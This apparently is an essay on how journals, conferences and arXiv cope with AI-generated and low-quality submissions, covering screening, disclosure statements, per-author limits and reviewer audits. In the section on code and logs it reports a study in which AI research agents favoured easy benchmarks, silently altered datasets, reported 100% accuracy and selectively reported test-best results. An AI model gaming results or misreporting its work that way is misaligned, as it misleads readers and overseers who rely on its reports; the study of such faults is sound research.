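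Screening papers before review takes modest effort. In *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026) describe how they screened 801 submissions to a workshop on the inner workings of neural networks. Software looked for invented references and for abstracts that seemed heavily AI-generated, and one of the organisers then read every flagged paper. They rejected 59 papers (7%) before review. Reviewers still complained frequently about low-effort AI-generated papers, so the screens evidently missed many.

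Reference checks will probably catch fewer people as authors switch to better tools. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from academic search tools that use LLMs and found that the tools almost never invent a source, because they retrieve real papers and verify the citations with ordinary code. They sometimes cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't support, though, and a reviewer can discover that only by reading the paper. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that detection tools in general have a "short useful lifetime", because AI changes and users react to whatever arXiv does. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) doubted that arXiv could enforce the ban at scale.

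### What code and logs reveal

Invented data is harder to find than an invented reference, but checking the underlying records helps. Carlisle found false data in far more trials after *Anaesthesia* began routinely asking for patients' individual results. When an AI system does the research, the equivalent records are its code and log of everything it tried.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two such systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of Sakana's AI Scientist. They invented a task that could not have been in either system's training data. The systems had to find a method for learning a hidden rule about strings of colored shapes, such as "there are exactly three triangles and the fourth shape is red". The researchers then looked for four kinds of bad practice.

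One was choosing convenient benchmarks, the standard datasets researchers use to compare methods. Each system had to pick four datasets from a list of 20, whose names gave no hint of their difficulty. When the AI Scientist could see the best previous score on each, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest of five levels. Without those scores, 18.0% did, about what chance would produce. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets, but in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four on the list, whatever they were. A random choice would do that about once in 4,845 runs.

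To test whether the systems would train on the test data, the investigators reversed 20% or 30% of its labels, so that a method that hadn't trained on them should score no more than about 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on the test data. But in five of its 20 runs, the AI Scientist used only part of the dataset it had been given or made up a new one, and in three of those it reported 100% accuracy. Agent Laboratory did much the same in two of its 20 runs. Agent Laboratory's papers did not mention the change of data, and some of the AI Scientist's didn't either.

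The systems were also free to choose how to score their results. The investigators defined two equally good measures and rigged the test data so that results looked better on one. They found no sign that either system favored that measure. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions listed first, and the AI Scientist used other measures entirely in 16 of 40 runs.

The most serious fault was selective reporting. Researchers are supposed to choose between versions of a method using development data and then run the winner once on the test data, because the best of many test scores is partly luck. A paper that broke this rule but reported only the winning version would look normal. Luo and colleagues gave each system five versions of a project to choose from, then switched the test scores so that the version with the worst development results had the best test score.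 The AI Scientist chose that version in 49.0% of 200 trials, up from none before the switch. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1.0% to 10.0%.

Luo and colleagues then had an LLM look for each of these faults in 200 projects, half of which had it:

| Fault | Correct verdicts from the paper alone | Correct verdicts with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Convenient benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Training on test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
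| Misused measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Given only the paper, the LLM did about as well as chance. Adding the logs and code raised the share of faulty projects it caught from 47.0% to 78.3%, and lowered the share of good projects it wrongly flagged from 44.3% to 30.0%. A 30% false-alarm rate is still far too high for automatic rejection. If 10% of submissions had a particular fault, only about 22% of the flagged papers would have it. An editor could use the flags to decide which code to read first.

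Both systems and the LLM that checked them date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. The systems also produced too few faults, so the investigators had to plant some and edit the logs to match. A dishonest author could also edit a log to hide a fault. Logs are therefore most useful for catching carelessness, especially when people submit a system's work without knowing what it did. Running the code again is a stronger check, though it takes computing time and someone has to look at the result.

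The investigators recommend that venues require logs and code with all research that AI systems carry out autonomously. This would add very little work for honest authors, since the systems produce both anyway. But a venue can demand the logs only if it knows an AI system did the research.

### Asking authors what they used

Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, argues that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences should require detailed statements of how authors used AI. The essay's own statement lists using an LLM to find facts, search for legal precedents, recall words and help with the bibliography. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would have authors describe what the tools did, such as searching for counterexamples or repairing a proof, but would not normally require them to name the product. Such a statement takes a few minutes to write and can help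 reviewers by identifying, for example, a proof step that deserves a second look because an AI model repaired it.

Disclosure does not catch anyone who lies, and Munger's experience with incomplete statements at reputable journals suggests that many authors leave things out. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) describes opening every new paper in two of arXiv's mathematics categories for a week in September 2026 to record what the authors said about AI. A count like this can measure how many authors disclose, but not whether those who say nothing used no AI or are hiding it. Editors can make the problem worse by holding honest statements against papers, because authors will then learn to say less.

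Arditi and colleagues suggest publishing the authors' names on all papers, including rejected ones, after anonymous review, so that people who submit many bad papers become known for it. This would require almost nothing of a venue. But ICLR has long done this and still needed to limit submissions, so embarrassment alone evidently doesn't deter enough bad submissions.

### Limits on each author

A limit on submissions per author works even if nobody can tell which papers are bad. At the workshop that Arditi and colleagues ran, the share of single-author papers rose from 9% in 2024 to 24% in 2026, and one person was first author of six papers. Single-author papers also tended to contain more AI-generated text. If a few people account for much of the growth, a limit can reduce the load without affecting most authors.

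For 2027, ICLR limits each author to 20 papers, of which only one may have no qualified reviewer among its authors. About 20% of the previous year's submissions had no qualified reviewer as an author. The chairs desk-rejected a quarter of these, and accepted the ones that reached full review at about half the rate of papers with an author on the program committee. They add that many of these papers were excellent. The 20-paper limit is mostly symbolic, since fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded it. The one-paper limit matters more, but it could block at most about 8% of all submissions, because only about 40% of the papers without a qualified reviewer had authors who submitted several such papers. ICLR admits that the one-paper limit also gives qualified reviewers a reason to sell or give away their names as co-authors.

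A flat limit on submissions per author can be unfair to junior researchers. If a supervisor has reached the limit, a student whose work needs the supervisor's name cannot submit it anywhere the limit applies. Counting each paper as one submission split equally among its authors would avoid this, but it would reward people for adding names. Shah (2026), in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, looks for a rule between the two.

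TMLR, the journal Shah helps edit, has adopted one version. Each author has a budget of 2 for the year, and a paper with *a* authors costs each of them

1 / (1 + 1/2^*p* + 1/3^*p* + … + 1/*a*^*p*)

TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* sets two numbers, from which *p* follows. Someone who always writes alone may submit two papers a year, and someone whose papers all have nine authors may submit nine. This makes *p* about 0.54 and gives these limits:

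| Authors on each paper | Cost to each author | Papers allowed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 6 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 9 |

Reviewers and editors may submit twice as many papers, which rewards them for checking other people's work. Desk-rejected papers count towards the limit, so authors can't send in many drafts to see which one gets through.

Shah derives the rule from a model of how readers assign credit, in which the first author of a paper with *a* authors gets 1/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*a*) of the credit. A first author gains nothing by padding the list if the share of an author's budget that a paper uses falls no faster than this as authors are added. That requires *p* = 1, which would allow only five papers a year with nine authors each. TMLR chose to be more generous to large teams, so under the same model an author who adds eight idle names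 to every paper can earn the credit of about 3.2 solo papers a year instead of 2. Shah acknowledges this weakness in the generous versions. However, padding also uses up the budgets of the eight others.

*JPART*, a public administration journal, limits submissions partly by quality. Authors may submit three papers a year, but only two if both are desk-rejected.

arXiv needed something for a much larger intake. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, which generated almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. From October 1, arXiv allowed each submitter two new papers a month and three under consideration at once. Boboris called this a stopgap. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October, as reported in Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint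 server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October has one more day than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. The limit may have slowed the growth, but one month is too little evidence to tell.

Avasthi (2026) objects that how much science arXiv can post each month now depends on its moderators' time, not on how much science people are doing. She is right that a limit on submissions delays good papers along with bad ones, and a researcher who uses AI well may be among the first to reach it. But moderators have only so much time, and without a limit the most prolific submitters take it from everyone else. A better objection is that limits do little against paper mills, whose customers may each want only one or two papers.

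### Restrictions on reviews and position papers

Some servers restrict kinds of paper instead of authors. Since October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has accepted review articles and position papers only if they have already passed peer review elsewhere (*Attention Authors*, 2025). The Decoder notes that arXiv had never officially accepted such papers, but moderators had let them in at their discretion. They are an obvious type to restrict because an LLM can write them without doing an experiment.

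SocArXiv went further and stopped accepting most papers about AI itself for about three months from November 2025, with exceptions for some empirical social science. Its director, Cohen (2026), says the pause was meant to relieve moderators and give the server time to write an AI policy, which it released in March.

These rules are quick to apply because a moderator can usually recognize a review article without judging its quality. But people who write good surveys have to wait, and journals and conferences have to review papers that arXiv would once have posted after a brief look. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, conclude from 230 publications and records that many kinds of safeguards move work and errors from one group to another. They also warn that a venue's adoption of a policy is no evidence that the policy works. arXiv's rule reduces the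 load on its moderators but adds to the work of reviewers, who are also scarce. The rule will also become less useful as AI systems make ordinary research papers, which it exempts, as easy to produce as review articles.

### Should venues judge a paper by its origin?

Several of these rules treat machine-written text as a warning sign, and some venues have banned it. But some mathematicians see no reason to exclude work because AI contributed to it. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes using LLMs to look for references, find counterexamples and try to prove things. He sees no good reason why a machine should be allowed to prove a minor lemma but not the main theorem. A venue that rejected every paper written with this kind of help would probably lose some sound work.

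András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the goal is to enlarge public knowledge, whether the discoveries come from people, AI or both. Guo separates correctness from credit, which people often confuse. Guo would judge whether a paper is correct by the same standard whoever or whatever wrote it, but credit its authors only for what standard AI tools could not have done. This removes much of the disagreement, because a hiring committee needs to know what the candidate contributed, while someone who wants to use a theorem needs to know only whether it is true.

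The practical reason to consider whether AI wrote a paper is that, for now, this predicts the paper's quality. Arditi and colleagues found that papers with heavily AI-generated text were much less likely to be accepted at their workshop. More than 90% of the papers chosen as highlights had under a quarter of their text flagged as AI-generated. Some reviewers may have recognized the style and marked it down, so the gap could partly reflect prejudice. But the organizers, who are specialists, also reported reading some abstracts three times without understanding the claims.

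Even if the pattern is real, it describes a group of papers and doesn't show that any particular one is faulty. A venue can reasonably use it to decide which papers to examine first, as long as someone then looks for a fault. Rejecting a paper for its style alone would penalize careful authors who needed help with English, and anyone who wanted to evade the rule could have the text reworded. The pattern also may not last, since models are improving quickly.

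If an AI judges the quality of papers, it may be too lenient on AI-generated ones. At the workshop, 24 heavily AI-generated papers received both human and AI-generated reviews, and scores were on average 1.38 points higher in the AI-generated reviews. The sample is small, and the people who let a chatbot write their reviews may have been more lenient anyway. Still, the gap is a reason not to leave decisions about such papers to AI reviewers alone.

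### Proofs that a computer can check

Who or what wrote a paper matters least when a check can establish whether its result is correct. If authors write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can verify that every step follows from the previous ones. The check works the same way whether an expert, a student or an LLM wrote the proof, and repeating it takes almost no effort. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim and decide whether the theorem is interesting.

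Proofs written in ordinary prose take more work to check, but everything needed to judge them is on the page. For instance, mathematicians verified an OpenAI model's counterexample to a conjecture by Paul Erdős without knowing how the model had found it. Idrissi asks two or three other models to find mistakes in promising arguments, then also reads the arguments critically, because the models' errors are not independent.

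A reviewer of a clinical trial or field study has a much harder job, because the paper reports events the reviewer didn't see, and a perfectly consistent account can be false. Ma concedes that science outside mathematics has nothing equivalent to a formal proof. A fake is harder to produce when it must include individual data, as the copied blocks of patients that Carlisle found suggest, but an LLM could probably help a fraudster generate a more convincing spreadsheet. These fields will have to rely more on evidence from outside the paper, such as a study plan registered in advance, a hospital's records, or another team's attempt to repeat the work. Those checks are slow, and AI does little to reduce the work they require.

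Computational research falls in between. A reviewer can run the code again, and in principle can catch every fault that Luo and colleagues found.

### What would a standing audit take?

Most of these measures came into use without anyone testing whether they improve decisions. A venue could find out by regularly sending its reviewers test papers, some with planted errors and some sound, and publishing how often they accept the flawed papers and reject the sound ones. No journal or conference appears to do this yet. The closest example is Shah's experiment at an AI conference, which had the program chairs' help but used variants of only one paper.

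A venue needs about 100 sound papers and 100 unsound ones to estimate the acceptance rate for each group to within 10 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting that reviewers accept 50% of sound papers and only 30% of unsound ones, it needs about 90 of each. If the rates are 40% and 30%, it needs about 350 of each. The papers have to be different, with different errors in the unsound ones, because a hundred reviews of one altered paper would reveal very little about the venue beyond how its reviewers handle that error.

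An audit could also help an editor detect a change in the unsound share of submissions that the overall acceptance rate doesn't reveal. If reviewers accept a share *s* of sound papers and *u* of unsound ones, and the venue accepts a share *A* of all papers, then the unsound share of submissions is (*s* − *A*)/(*s* − *u*). With *s* at 40%, *u* at 30% and *A* at 34%, it is 60%. But when *s* and *u* are this close, a small error in *s* changes the estimate a lot. If *s* were really 38% or 42%, the unsound share would be 50% or 67%, and measuring *s* to within two points would take about 2,300 sound papers. The method is practical only where reviewers are much better than this at telling sound papers from unsound ones.

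Large venues could easily handle 200 test papers. That many would add less than 1% to submissions to the main track of NeurIPS in 2025, or under five minutes of work per reviewer if each paper got four two-hour reviews. TMLR is smaller. *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) lists 2,026 reviewers and about 150 submissions a month. With three two-hour reviews per paper, 200 tests would take 1,200 hours, or about 36 minutes per reviewer, and would have raised that year's submissions by 11%. A journal that receives 100 papers a year could not run 200 tests alone, but ten similar journals could share them and publish a joint figure.

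Finding sound papers is harder than finding unsound ones, because reviewers may recognize a published paper and a new one takes months to write. Authors could help by letting the venue plant an error in a copy of their submission and send it to a second set of reviewers. The original would be the control, and since it needs reviewing anyway, this would halve the extra work. The original might contain other errors, but the comparison would still measure how much difference the planted one made. TMLR would have to change its procedure, because it makes papers public once it has assigned reviewers, which would put the altered copy online.

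Someone other than the venue should choose the errors, because a venue could make its reviewers look good by planting obvious ones. A scientific society or funder could commission a common pool of test papers and pay for the administration, though volunteers would still do the reviewing unless someone paid reviewers too. A shared pool would also make it easier to publish the results, because a conference that alone reported accepting a third of unsound papers would give its rivals an advantage, even if they accept half.
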